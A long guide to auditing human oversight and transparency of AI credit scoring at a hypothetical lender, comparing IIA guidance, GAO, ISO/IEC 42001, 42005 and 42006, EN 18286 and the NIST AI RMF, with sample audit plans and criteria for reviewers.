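- The auditor should verify how the organisation tests and reviews the AI, before and after deployment, to ensure that it meets its objectives and is free of bias. This is about the system as a whole, not about a particular applicant.
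- AI-related data should be transparent, explainable and responsible. Here the IIA applies its attributes to data, although applicants are more likely to want an explanation of the decision.

The lender could score well on the whole checklist while its reviewers approved whatever the model recommended.

The omission is odd, because elsewhere in the same document the IIA names two main aims for auditors who can't know everything about a system's inner workings. The aims are to help the organisation assess whether its input data is as accurate as possible, and to understand how the organisation examines the output. The second aim gives the lender's auditor good grounds for adding items on review to the checklist.

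### The older "human factor"

The first version of the framework came out as a three-part series in 2017 and 2018. The opening part had six components. One of them, "the human factor", mostly covers the IIA's concern that people who develop algorithms would build in their own errors and biases. In this component, people are mainly a source of risk and only occasionally a safeguard, so it provides little of the missing material on oversight.

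The third part, the IIA's *Artificial Intelligence III* (copyright 2018), comes closer to what the lender's auditor needs. In a passage on "meaning making", it argues that people must be able to make sense of AI outputs, and it suggests reviewing the outputs together with the meaning people derived from them. For black boxes, it suggests interviewing the people responsible for AI outcomes to verify that they understand the underlying algorithms and can explain them.

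The lender's auditor could give each reviewer five past applications with their scores, ask what each score means for the chance of repayment, and compare the answers with the supplier's manual. A reviewer who thinks 540 means a 54% chance of repayment has misinterpreted the score.

The 2018 text also gives a lending example. A borrower with a long record of repaying on time looks low-risk, but the lender's statistical model doesn't account for tax benefits that have been helping to support the mortgage and are about to expire. The IIA's remedy was better data, with experts to guide the modelling. A well-informed reviewer might also catch such a case, but only if the lender lets reviewers act on information that isn't in the model.

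In 2023 the IIA still considered the original framework largely relevant. IIA Netherlands' *An Updated Auditing Framework for the Ever-Changing World of AI* (2024) announced the four-part update in January 2024. The new version has more on governance and generative AI, but the checklist doesn't include the exercise on meaning. Auditors can still use that exercise, but they need to take care with references because the 2018 text cites the profession's old standards by number, and the IIA has since replaced them. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) matches the old provisions to the new ones.

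The newest additions are the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools*, four questionnaires for IIA members. In August, IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) described them as recent.

| Questionnaire | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Audit committee | To assess whether internal audit's plan covers AI adequately |
| Enterprise risk management | To assess how well management handles AI risks |
| Board | To help auditors assess the board's oversight of AI governance |
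| Management | To help auditors understand how management handles and reports on AI risks |

All four concern the upper and middle parts of an organisation, so the lender's auditor will have to write separate questions for the reviewers. The auditor might well start with them, because reviewers know whether the process managers describe is followed when 60 files are left at half past four.

### What binds an internal auditor

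The IIA's professional framework has three layers. The Global Internal Audit Standards, in effect since 9 January 2025, are mandatory. So are the Topical Requirements, which set a minimum for auditing particular risks. Global Guidance is only recommended. The AI framework appears to be outside all three layers, because the IIA (2024) labels it "related content".

The Standards apply to an AI audit as they do to any other. Standard 9.1 requires the head of internal audit to understand the organisation's governance, risk management and control processes to develop an effective audit plan. Under Standard 13.4, internal auditors must use the criteria set by the board and senior management if those criteria are adequate, and otherwise settle on suitable ones in discussion with them. The auditor at the lender therefore has to discuss the proposed criterion on review times with the board and senior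 management before using it.

Topical Requirements are more specific. The IIA's *Anti-Corruption Topical Requirement* (2026), a consultation draft from June, follows the usual form, with sections on governance, risk management and controls that each list what internal auditors "must assess". One item is whether the people responsible for anti-corruption work have enough training, authority, resources and autonomy. A similar requirement for people who review AI outputs would go further than anything in the AI checklist.

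No such requirement exists for AI. In March, *IPPF Update* (Seeuws, 2026) set out the IIA's plans for the year, and AI wasn't among the topics.

| Topic | Binding from | Possible relevance to the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 5 February 2026 | Access to applicants' data and to the model |
| Third parties | September 2026 | The lender buys its scoring model |
| Organisational behaviour | 15 December 2026 | Pressure on reviewers to work too fast |
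| Organisational resilience | 30 April 2027 | What happens when the model is unavailable |
| Anti-corruption | Draft published June 2026 | Slight |
| Talent management | Consultation planned for 2026 | Reviewers' skills |
| Fraud risk management | Consultation planned for 2026 | False applications |

In November 2026 the IIA's *Public Consultation* page listed no drafts open for comment. *What are Topical Requirements?* explains that the process for issuing a Topical Requirement includes a 45-day consultation and a 12-month wait before it takes effect. Even if the IIA published a draft on AI on 1 January 2027 and approved it as soon as comments closed, the requirement could not take effect before February 2028.

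It also wouldn't force anyone to audit AI. Benito Ybarra, an IIA executive, explained in CPA Practice Advisor's *The Institute of Internal Auditors Releases the Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* that Topical Requirements don't oblige auditors to examine a particular topic. They set a minimum for assurance work when the auditor's risk assessment identifies the topic, or when the topic comes up during an audit or in a request for one. They are only recommended for advisory work.

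The third-party requirement is the one most likely to apply unexpectedly to the lender's auditor, because even if the plan is about reviewers and letters, the audit soon reaches a model that another company built. The auditor then has to consider each item in the requirement and document why any item doesn't apply. KPMG (2026) advises internal auditors to make these decisions when setting the scope, because otherwise the work tends to become paperwork at the end. An auditor who already uses another framework needn't repeat the work, but must be able to show that it covers the applicable items.

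The organisational behaviour requirement takes effect on 15 December 2026. It will apply to an audit that starts in January 2027 if, for example, interviews suggest that managers praise reviewers for speed and question them whenever they overturn a score.

### Guides from public auditors and ISACA

Public auditors have their own guides, some of which are stronger on oversight. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published its AI Accountability Framework in June 2021. According to AuditBoard's *5 AI Auditing Frameworks to Encourage Accountability*, the framework is meant to help managers ensure accountability and responsible use of AI in government.

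GAO groups 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and adds questions and procedures for auditors. One practice, missing from the IIA's checklist, is to define procedures for human supervision of the AI system. Another is to give outside stakeholders information about the system's design, operation and limitations. Explainability has no separate practice, so an auditor interested in the reasons for individual decisions would have to work from the practices on transparency and documentation.

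The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint paper, *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020), that covers the models in more depth. It follows a system from planning and data through development to use, and treats explainability and fairness as parts of evaluating the model. The audit offices also warn that an organisation that buys a ready-made system may not understand it well enough to run it. They wrote this with public bodies in mind, but the warning fits the lender's reviewers fairly well. Oversight depends partly on explainability, since a reviewer who doesn't understand a score has little basis for rejecting it.

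ISACA, an association for IT auditors and related professions, focuses more on how to approach an audit of AI. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, reproduces an ISACA table of common difficulties and suggested answers. Where auditing frameworks are immature, ISACA suggests adopting and adapting existing ones. Where a use of AI has few precedents, it recommends explaining AI proactively to stakeholders. This explanation comes from the auditor and won't help an applicant who wants to know why they were refused. For oversight, an auditor could follow the first suggestion by adapting COBIT, ISACA's framework for governing IT, which the IIA also mentions as a basis for assessing controls.

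None of these guides binds the lender. The IIA's *Advancing Standardized Artificial Intelligence Safeguards to Protect Canadians* (2026), a letter to Canada's AI minister, recommends firmer expectations for federal departments through a government-wide directive on internal audit for AI. The directive would give them a common framework for managing AI risks and obtaining independent assurance. The letter doesn't mention human review of individual decisions.

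For the lender, the most useful combination is the IIA's first steps and inventory, the 2018 exercise on meaning, and GAO's practice on human supervision. A manager may fairly ask why a private lender's audit uses a line from a guide for federal agencies. The auditor can answer that the line fills a gap in the lender's own policy, and that the lender may propose something better before the work begins.

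### The lender's audit plan

The auditor might estimate the work as follows.

| Question | Planned work | Days | Expected assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI does the lender use, and who supervises it? | Inventory and interviews, including the three reviewers | 4 | Reasonable |
| What must the scoring company disclose? | Read the contract, manual and any SOC report; apply the third-party requirement | 4 | Reasonable |
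| Can reviewers overturn a refusal, and do they? | Check system permissions and past reversals | 3 | Reasonable |
| Did a reviewer open every borderline file before refusal? | Compare a sample of refusals with the access log | 4 | Reasonable |
| Do reviewers understand the scores and have enough time? | Exercise with past files; timed reviews | 6 | Limited |
| Does anyone monitor the 1,600 automatic decisions? | Read monitoring reports; interview the person who can stop the model | 4 | Reasonable |
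| Do the refusal letters give the real reasons? | Specialist compares letters with the model's behaviour | 8 | Limited |

The total is 33 days. The levels in the last column show how confident the auditor is in each answer, not how well the lender's controls work.

The auditor should check permissions before timing any reviews. If the software allows only a manager to reverse a refusal, the reviewers are really making recommendations, and the auditor needs to know how much time the manager has. The auditor should also interview the reviewers early, before the head of lending can brief them on the audit.

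An internal auditor who advised the lender on choosing the scoring model shouldn't lead the audit of that model, and the specialist who examines the letters shouldn't come from the company that supplied the language model.

If the audit committee decides that 33 days is too many, it would be better to narrow the question that takes the most days than to cut a day from every line, which would leave the auditor with seven weak answers. For example, the auditor could test only letters to applicants with less than a year of credit history, for whom the supplier has already admitted that the scores are unreliable. The auditor would then have to state in the report that they didn't test anyone else's letters.

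## Auditing the organisation against ISO/IEC 42001

The lender's audit plan starts with checks on individual decisions, such as who opened which file and whether a refusal letter gave the real reason. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 examines the organisation, checking whether it has a working system for managing its AI, with people in charge, assessed risks and a way to correct mistakes.

The text is the same in every edition. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the 2023 original without deviations. CEN approved the same text as a European Standard on 13 March 2026, according to iTeh's catalogue entry, *Information technology*.

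### Requirements, controls and guidance

The main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, under headings that ISO uses for all its management system standards. A company that already runs a management system for quality or information security will recognise most of the requirements.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the lender might show |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Determine its role, the interested parties and the boundaries of the management system | A scope statement that covers both the scoring model and the letter-writing model |
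| 5 Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A policy approved by the executives |
| 6 Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and set objectives | A risk assessment and a list of controls |
| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent people and controlled documents | Reviewers' training records |
| 8 Operation | Apply the controls and repeat the assessments | Monitoring reports |
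| 9 Performance evaluation | Measure results, conduct internal audits and hold management reviews | Audit reports and minutes |
| 10 Improvement | Correct nonconformities and deal with their causes | A record of what happened after the nine unopened files |

Annex A adds 38 reference controls in nine groups. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a procedure or a device. Annex A states each control as a short requirement, for example that the organisation shall document a policy for developing or using AI.

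Annex B gives guidance on how to implement the controls in Annex A. It is less binding than Annex A, although ISO and IEC label it "normative". Its guidance uses "should", and organisations may extend it, modify it or replace it with their own approach. Clause 6.1.3 does require an organisation to consider the guidance when it plans its controls. An auditor can ask the lender for evidence that it did so, but can't report a nonconformity just because the lender chose a different approach.

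### The Statement of Applicability

The organisation doesn't have to use all 38 controls in Annex A. It assesses its risks and decides which controls it needs to treat them. It then checks its choice against the annex to make sure it hasn't missed anything necessary, and adds its own controls if the annex doesn't go far enough. It lists the necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability, where it also justifies what it included and excluded. The designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

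An organisation can justify an exclusion by showing that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary and that no law or contract requires it. The lender buys its models, so it could reasonably exclude the control on documenting how they were designed. It would have more trouble using a lack of complaints last year to justify excluding the control on external reporting, which gives people a way to report harm, because applicants may not have known where to complain.

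The auditor should read the statement alongside the risk assessment. If the lender has listed "reviewers accept wrong scores" as a serious risk that needs treatment, but no control in the statement addresses it, that is a nonconformity with clause 6.1.3. The auditor can establish this without opening any loan files.

Some companies publish their statements; SAP's, for example, compares its controls with Annex A. If the scoring company doesn't publish its own, the lender's auditor should ask for it, because a certificate gives the statement's version but needn't list the exclusions.

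### Transparency controls and the missing applicant

Six controls bear directly on transparency.

- **Technical documentation (A.6.2.7).** The organisation determines which documents each group of interested parties needs and provides them in a suitable form.
- **Event logs (A.6.2.8).** It decides when the system should keep logs, which must include whenever the system is in use.
- **Information for users (A.8.2).** It determines what information users need and provides it.
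- **External reporting (A.8.3).** It gives interested parties a way to report adverse effects.
- **Communication of incidents (A.8.4).** It has a documented plan for telling users about incidents.
- **Information for interested parties (A.8.5).** It determines and documents its obligations to report information about the system.

Much depends on the word "determine". The organisation itself decides what information is necessary, so two lenders with the same model could give their reviewers quite different information and both conform. Annex B suggests what to include, such as the system's accuracy, its needs for human oversight, and how and when to override it. (ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency taxonomy, has more detailed categories.)

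The refused applicant is in a weaker position than the reviewer. ISO and IEC distinguish the users of an AI system from its "subjects", the people whose data it processes. The reviewer is clearly a user, but an applicant who fills in a form and receives a letter may be only a subject. In that case A.8.2 doesn't help the applicant, and A.8.5 requires the lender only to work out and document what it is obliged to report. If no law, contract or commitment obliges the lender to give reasons for a refusal, the lender could conform to A.8.5 by recording that fact.

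External reporting is more useful to applicants, because it covers any interested party and Annex B mentions unfairness as something they might report. An auditor can test it by trying to report an unfair refusal through the lender's website, as an applicant would.

### No control is named for human oversight

The phrase "human oversight" doesn't appear anywhere in Annex A, which lists the standard's 38 controls. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), written by a manager at the certification firm Schellman, includes human oversight among the subjects of the standard's AI-specific controls. That is true only if the guidance counts as part of the controls.

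The guidance mentions human oversight in seven places. Annex B suggests assigning responsibility for oversight, counting the people who do it among the system's resources, describing it in impact assessments, and planning for it when developing a system. It also suggests telling users when a system needs oversight and making sure oversight happens where the system's instructions require it.

The fullest passage is the guidance on A.9.3, the control on objectives for responsible use. Organisations should determine where in a system's life cycle "meaningful human oversight" belongs. This can include having reviewers who check outputs and have the authority to override decisions. The people involved should be trained and should understand both the system's instructions and their own duties. The passage would make a good starting point for a job description at the lender, but it has nothing on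 how much time a reviewer needs. (In its mapping between the two frameworks, NIST also matches its own outcome on oversight roles mainly to Annex B.)

An auditor therefore can't write "no human oversight, contrary to Annex A". NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board that reproduces the rules for certifiers, states that a certifier must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement and identify the evidence in detail. An auditor who finds a failure of oversight has to look elsewhere for that requirement, and there are several possible sources.

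Under clause 7.2, the lender must determine what competence its reviewers need and ensure that they have it. If a reviewer thinks a score of 540 means a 54% chance of repayment, that is good evidence that the lender has not met this requirement.

The provider's instructions can also call for human review. Control A.9.4 requires the organisation to use a system according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation. If the lender's Statement of Applicability includes A.9.4, the lender has to provide any human review the manual calls for.

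An internal audit under clause 9.2 checks conformity with the organisation's own requirements as well as the standard's, so the auditor can also use the lender's rules as criteria, including its policy on opening borderline files.

Clause 8.1 is probably the most useful here. If the lender relies on reviewers to reduce the risk of wrong refusals, then review is a control, and the lender must monitor whether it is effective. But ISO and IEC define effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A lender that planned only for reviewers to open every file therefore faces a much easier test than one that planned for them to catch most of the model's mistakes.

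### Evidence for four controls

Here is how an auditor might examine two of the controls on transparency and two on the use of AI, assuming the lender has included all four in its statement.

| Control | Evidence to request | Typical nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | The lender's decision on when to keep logs, and the logs for a few days that the auditor picks | The letter-writing model has been running for months without logs |
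| Information for users (A.8.2) | The lender's list of what reviewers need to know, and proof that they received it | The lender never decided what reviewers need to know, and the provider's warning is in a folder they haven't heard of |
| Processes for responsible use (A.9.2) | Written procedures for approving and using AI, and the records of a recent purchase | Customer service bought the language model, and no written process covers its use |
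| Intended use (A.9.4) | The provider's manual, and a sample of decisions to compare with it | The manual requires human review of applicants with less than a year of credit history, and the lender refuses some of them automatically |

Annex B's examples of what to log under the first control, A.6.2.8, are about the AI system: when somebody used it, what data it processed, and which outputs fell outside its intended range. They don't include what a reviewer did afterwards. The lender could log every one of its 2,000 daily scores, conform to A.6.2.8, and still have no record of how long anyone looked at a file.

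For the fourth control, the exact wording of the manual matters. The lender's copy warns only that scores are unreliable for people with short credit histories. If the manual doesn't say what to do about them, the lender can argue that it is using the model as intended, and the auditor has a concern but perhaps not a nonconformity. The provider can therefore reduce its customers' obligations by writing a vaguer manual. The auditor's best response is to check the warning against the lender's risk assessment and ask how the lender has treated the risk.

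### Assessing effects on people: ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI system impact assessment as well as a risk assessment. The impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and societies, whereas ordinary risk assessments often concentrate on what could go wrong for the company. Under clause 6.1.4, the impact assessment must cover the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. The organisation must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. Under clause 8.4, it must repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes.

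ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing the impacts of AI systems. It recommends assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after deployment (ISO, 2025). The law firm CMS's summary, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, says organisations "must" follow the steps in the standard, but these are only recommendations, so an auditor shouldn't copy that wording into a finding.

As CMS explains, the organisation first decides which systems and people the assessment covers and who is responsible for it. A quick initial screening can show whether a system needs a full assessment. The organisation also sets thresholds for sensitive uses and sends those uses to someone more senior for approval. The assessors describe the system, its data, its intended and unintended uses, and the people it affects, some of whom they should consult. They estimate how large and how likely each benefit or harm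 is. Someone then signs off the result, and the organisation reviews it when the use, the data or the law changes. The annexes include a classification of harms and benefits and a template for the finished document.

The completed assessment can be very useful for auditing oversight, because Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that the assessment describe the role of humans, including the tools and processes they use to avoid harm. Suppose the lender's assessment states that wrong refusals are unlikely because an experienced person reviews every borderline case. When the lender wrote this, it had 150 borderline cases and 21 hours of reviewing time a day, which allowed eight minutes and 24 seconds for each case. The lender later widened the borderline range, and the number of cases rose to 400 a day.

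The auditor can ask to see the assessment that the lender made before this change. If there isn't one, the lender probably failed to meet clause 8.4, since cutting the reviewers' time by more than half seems a significant change. The auditor can therefore connect this clause to the reviewers' workload, but it only requires the lender to reconsider the effects of the change. The managers could read the new assessment, accept the higher risk and leave the team as it is.

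### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

An organisation can apply ISO/IEC 42001 without asking anyone to certify it. If it wants a certificate, the certifier should follow ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules on AI to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to NABCB, each auditor needs the following:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work involving AI
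- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing management systems, or three such audits, in the past five years

The team as a whole must also know all the controls in Annex A, how to assess risks and impacts, and the technology it is auditing. It must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. These requirements don't include knowledge of how people respond to automated advice, which an auditor would most want when examining the lender's reviewers.

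An audit team leader normally needs experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three information security audits can replace them, so the leader of an AI audit team may have little experience of auditing AI management. A client can ask about the leader's experience, because the certifier must provide background information on team members on request and allow the client enough time to object.

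The certifier mustn't advise the client on managing AI or carry out the client's internal audits. The people who did the certification audit can't decide whether to grant the certificate.

Audit time depends largely on headcount. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives an estimate of five auditor days for an AI producer with one to ten people in the relevant processes. Five eight-hour days spread evenly over seven clauses and 38 controls would leave less than an hour for each. The lender buys its models, so its figure could differ. By comparison, the internal auditor's plan set aside six days just to check whether three reviewers understand the scores and have enough time.

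Headcount is also an odd measure of how much harm a system could do. If a lender replaced half its reviewers with software, its headcount would fall even though more of its decisions would go unchecked. The general rules also require certifiers to consider complexity, outsourcing and risk, so a good certifier would add time to the audit. The certifier must record why it chose the audit's duration, and the lender's internal auditor should ask to see that record.

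### What a certificate shows

The certifier audits in two stages. In stage 1, it examines the design of the management system, mainly through documents, and judges whether the client is ready. In stage 2, it checks whether the client has put the system into effect and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. Sigman estimates one or two days for stage 1 and one to three weeks for stage 2, depending on the scope. Shorter surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a full recertification audit in the third.

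An organisation can be certified even if the certifier finds nonconformities. The certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major ones, but for minor ones it only needs to accept the client's plan to correct them. The certifier also examines only a sample of the evidence and must include a disclaimer about this in the audit report. The client may withhold confidential material, such as source code, if the certifier decides that it can audit the management system adequately without that material.

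Readers can test a certificate by setting it beside the claims that people might want to base on it.

| Claim | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| The company has a process for managing AI risks | Yes, within the stated scope |
| The company follows its own AI procedures | Yes, on the basis of a sample |
| The scoring model is explainable | No. Explainability is one of the objectives that a company may choose |
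| Reviewers catch the model's mistakes | Only if the company made this a planned result and the certifier tested it |
| The company complies with the law | No. The general rules state that this isn't a legal compliance audit |

The certificate's scope deserves careful reading. If the scoring company is certified for "AI-assisted customer support", its certificate may be genuine but has no bearing on the model that the lender bought. ISO/IEC 42006 limits how far a company can narrow its scope, because the certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Customers can still overlook the scope if they look only at the logo.

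The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The scoring company may therefore advertise that its management system is certified, but it may not put the certification mark on the model or describe the model as certified.

Who issued the certificate also matters. An accreditation body examines an accredited certifier's procedures and competence and watches it conduct an audit. Sigman recalls that before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 had come out, one organisation claimed to be the first to hold a certificate for it.

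### The case for certification

Supporters of certification can point out that it brings in outside auditors every year to interview staff, watch the work and check whether the company has corrected its mistakes. To prepare, managers have to name the people responsible for AI, assess its risks and carry out internal audits, all of which companies easily postpone. A certificate also spares the company from answering the same long questionnaire from every customer. According to Sigman, Microsoft requires a certificate from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. NIST's framework has no internationally accepted certificate.

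Certification also gives the public another place to complain. Certifiers must have a complaints process, and when a complaint concerns a certified client, they must consider how effective the client's management system is. They can also audit the client at short notice. A consumer body that had collected 50 confusing refusal letters from a lender could send them to the lender's certifier as well as to the lender.

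These advantages are real, but they come from better organisation. A well-organised company is more likely to notice that its reviewers are overworked, but it can still be pursuing the wrong target. Sigman also lists stakeholders' trust, a competitive edge and "ethical AI management validation" among the benefits but offers no measurements of them, and Schellman sells certification audits.

A supplier's good management doesn't pass to its customers either. Oracle's *ISO 42001 principles into practice* describes how the company applies the standard to its own products. Oracle takes responsibility for verifying that the underlying models meet its standards of fairness and robustness, and leaves customers to decide whether human oversight applies to sensitive decisions. This division is reasonable because Oracle can't supervise another company's staff, but it means the lender could buy every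 model from a certified supplier and still have nobody checking refusals.

If the lender had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its auditor could rely on the certifier's work for some questions about policies, roles and document control, after reading the certifier's report and checking the certificate's scope. The days saved would be better spent on the reviewers and the letters.

### How EN 18286 differs

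EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for AI providers, also concerns an organisation's processes. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post written when the standard was still a draft, adamleonsmith explains that "quality" there means compliance with the AI Act's obligations for providers. But under ISO/IEC 42001, a company largely sets its own objectives, though it must take account of the laws that apply to it.

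A provider therefore can't select from a list of controls under the European standard, as it can in the Statement of Applicability. Article 17 of the Act lists what a provider's quality system must contain, including procedures for testing, for monitoring systems after sale and for reporting serious incidents. If the scoring company found incident reporting inconvenient, it might try to justify a narrower approach under ISO/IEC 42001, but it couldn't do so under EN 18286. The draft included notes and a comparison of the two structures so that companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 needn't start again.

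For most high-risk systems, the Act lets providers verify their own quality systems. Assessment by an outside body is mainly for biometric identification. The scoring company could therefore have a quality system under EN 18286 that creates a presumption of conformity with the Act but that no outsider has examined, as well as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an independent certifier that creates no such presumption. The lender's auditor should ask who checked the company against each standard.

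### A certified lender with no time to review

Suppose the lender now applies for a certificate covering "the use of AI in consumer lending". Its risk assessment includes the wrongful refusal of borderline applicants, and it treats that risk with human review. Its measurable objective is that a reviewer opens every borderline application before the lender refuses it. It has given the reviewers the provider's manual, trained them and recorded the training. The certifier finds the documents satisfactory and moves on to stage 2.

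There, the certifier samples 60 refusals and finds the nine without a log entry. The lender isn't following its own procedure, so the certifier records a minor nonconformity. The lender proposes to change its software so that nobody can refuse a borderline application until a reviewer has opened the file. The certifier accepts the plan and grants the certificate. At the first surveillance audit, all 60 files in the new sample have log entries.

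The reviewers still have three minutes and nine seconds for a job that takes six minutes when done carefully. The correction may have made the problem slightly worse, because they now have to open the files they used to skip.

An alert certifier might notice the pace and ask whether the control is effective. The lender would answer that it planned for reviewers to open every file, and that they do. The certifier could fairly reply that the risk was wrongful refusal, which opening a file doesn't prevent. But I wouldn't count on every certifier to press this point.

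Reviewing 400 files a day at six minutes each takes 40 hours, or six reviewers instead of three, but even a certifier who pressed the issue couldn't tell the lender to add reviewers, because certifiers may not recommend specific solutions. The lender's internal auditor may, and could propose that the lender add a control of its own to the Statement of Applicability, under which management measures how long a careful review takes and assigns no more files than the team can review at that pace. If the lender agreed, a certifier could record a shortage of reviewers as a nonconformity.

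## Checking risk management against the NIST AI RMF

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and the lender could not get a recognised certificate for following it. An auditor can still draw good criteria from it, but has to specify who must act, how well they must do it, and what would count as proof.

### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk. Map establishes the context, including what a system is for, whom it could affect and what might go wrong. Under Measure, the organisation tests and monitors the system for the risks it has mapped, and under Manage it decides what to do about them. Govern applies throughout the other three. NIST expects most organisations to set up Govern first and then move on to Map, which should give them enough information for an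 initial decision on whether to use the system.

At the lender, Govern covers deciding who may overturn a refusal. Map covers finding that scores are unreliable for people with short credit histories, Measure covers counting how often reviewers catch those unreliable scores, and Manage covers switching the model off.

NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome. Map 3.5, for example, begins "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". This wording doesn't specify who defines the processes, whereas a control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 states what the organisation shall do. It also doesn't specify how good the processes have to be or how often they are assessed.

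NIST also warns that the actions in the framework aren't a checklist, and organisations may select the subcategories that suit them. A score such as "50 out of 72" therefore means very little, because the lender might have left out the other 22 for good reasons or might have left out everything that concerns people. The auditor should first ask which subcategories the lender has adopted. If it has adopted none, the auditor can still propose criteria based on the subcategories, as with any other guidance.

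### What the wording covers

Eight subcategories bear most directly on transparency and human oversight.

| Subcategory | Outcome, in short | How a weak system could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2 | Policies and procedures define and distinguish people's roles in working with AI and overseeing it | Nobody follows the policy |
| Map 2.2 | Documents cover the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help them decide | Reviewers have never seen the documents |
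| Map 3.4 | The organisation defines, assesses and documents processes for making operators proficient | Reviewers take the course and still misread scores |
| Map 3.5 | It does the same for human oversight, in line with its own policies | Its policy requires only that someone open the file |
| Measure 2.8 | It examines and documents risks related to transparency and accountability | It records that applicants get poor reasons, and accepts the risk |
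| Measure 2.9 | It explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets the output in context | The explanation reaches only the developers |
| Manage 2.4 | People have the means, and understand their responsibility, to bypass or switch off a system that isn't performing as intended | The model performs as intended and treats people badly |
| Manage 4.1 | It carries out a monitoring plan that includes ways to appeal and override | Few applicants can find the appeal form |

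The AI RMF Playbook, NIST's online companion to the framework, recommends under Govern 3.2 distinguishing people who oversee a system from people who use it. The lender's reviewers do both, because they use the score to reach a decision and are also supposed to notice when it is wrong. The lender could have someone else look at the pattern of their decisions. At a minimum, its policy should state what each person is allowed to change.

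Map 2.2 concerns information for "AI actors". NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) uses the OECD's definition of the term, which covers people and organisations that play an active role in an AI system's life cycle. A reviewer clearly qualifies, but a refused applicant probably doesn't. Measure 3.3 serves applicants better because it calls for processes that let end users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes. An auditor who searched the framework only for the word "transparency" would miss this measure.

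Proficiency under Map 3.4 doesn't require technical training. In the Playbook, NIST gives the example of physicians, who apply their medical knowledge when using an AI system and don't need to know data science. The lender's reviewers can be proficient without knowing how the model was trained, as long as they can judge a loan application and know which scores to distrust.

The Playbook's suggestions for Measure 2.8 include some of the most useful evidence on oversight, although the measure itself looks weak because an organisation can meet it by writing down its risks. NIST suggests keeping statistics on overrides, complaints, response times and how disputes were adjudicated. With these statistics, the lender could tell the auditor how many borderline refusals its reviewers reversed last month and how long applicants waited for a reply. For Measure 2.9, the suggestions include testing explanations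 with the people who will use them, a subject that NIST IR 8312 treats separately.

Manage 2.4 requires people to understand their responsibilities, which an auditor can check by asking them. If the head of lending and the IT manager give different names for the person who can stop the model on a Saturday, the lender hasn't met that part of the outcome. NIST also suggests setting thresholds for bypassing a system and planning for a backup. At six minutes per application, reviewing all 2,000 by hand would take 200 hours a day, and the lender's team has only 21 hours available. Without another backup, stopping the model would stop most of the lending, so a manager would be slow to do it.

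The Playbook is less helpful for Manage 4.1. The subcategory mentions appeal and override, but none of the suggested actions deals with either. The statistics under Measure 2.8 are a better starting point.

### Turning Map 3.5 into a criterion

Some organisations have already written their own rules from the framework. State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) links the state's expectations for human review to NIST's subcategories. Under these expectations, a reviewer should be able to say honestly, before releasing work done with AI, that they are responsible for it and accept the blame if it is wrong. This makes a particular person responsible for the decision, which NIST's wording doesn't. However, an auditor can't test whether the reviewer means it, and a conscientious reviewer with three minutes per file could mean it and still miss an error.

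The difficult part of Map 3.5 for the lender is assessing its human oversight. NIST advises organisations to evaluate their oversight practices for validity and reliability, and to test them again after extensive changes. In high-stakes settings, it considers evaluation before deployment vital. At the lender, validity means that reviewers catch wrongful refusals, and reliability means that two reviewers with the same file reach the same decision. The example below deals with validity.

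The auditor might propose this criterion: "The head of lending tests the review of borderline applications before relying on it, at least once a year after that, and whenever the number of files per reviewer changes by more than a fifth. The results meet the thresholds the board has approved." The criterion now has a responsible person, a timetable and a standard to meet.

NIST sets no threshold for how many of the model's errors reviewers must catch, so the lender has to derive one from the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose the lender estimates from its records that the model wrongly recommends refusal in 20 of the 400 borderline files each day, and the board will tolerate four wrongful refusals a day among them. The reviewers then have to catch the other 16, or 80%.

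This threshold isn't enough by itself, because reviewers who approved everybody would catch every wrongful refusal. The board therefore also decides that reviewers may reverse no more than 10% of sound refusals. It has to define "wrongful" too. A refusal could count as wrongful if two senior lending officers, working separately and without a time limit, both conclude that the application meets the lending policy.

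As evidence, the auditor requests the test files, the senior officers' judgements, the reviewers' decisions with times, a record of the workload on the day of the test, and the minutes of the meeting at which the board approved the thresholds.

The auditor recalculates the results from the individual decisions, checks that reviewers worked at their normal pace during the test, and checks whether the workload has changed since.

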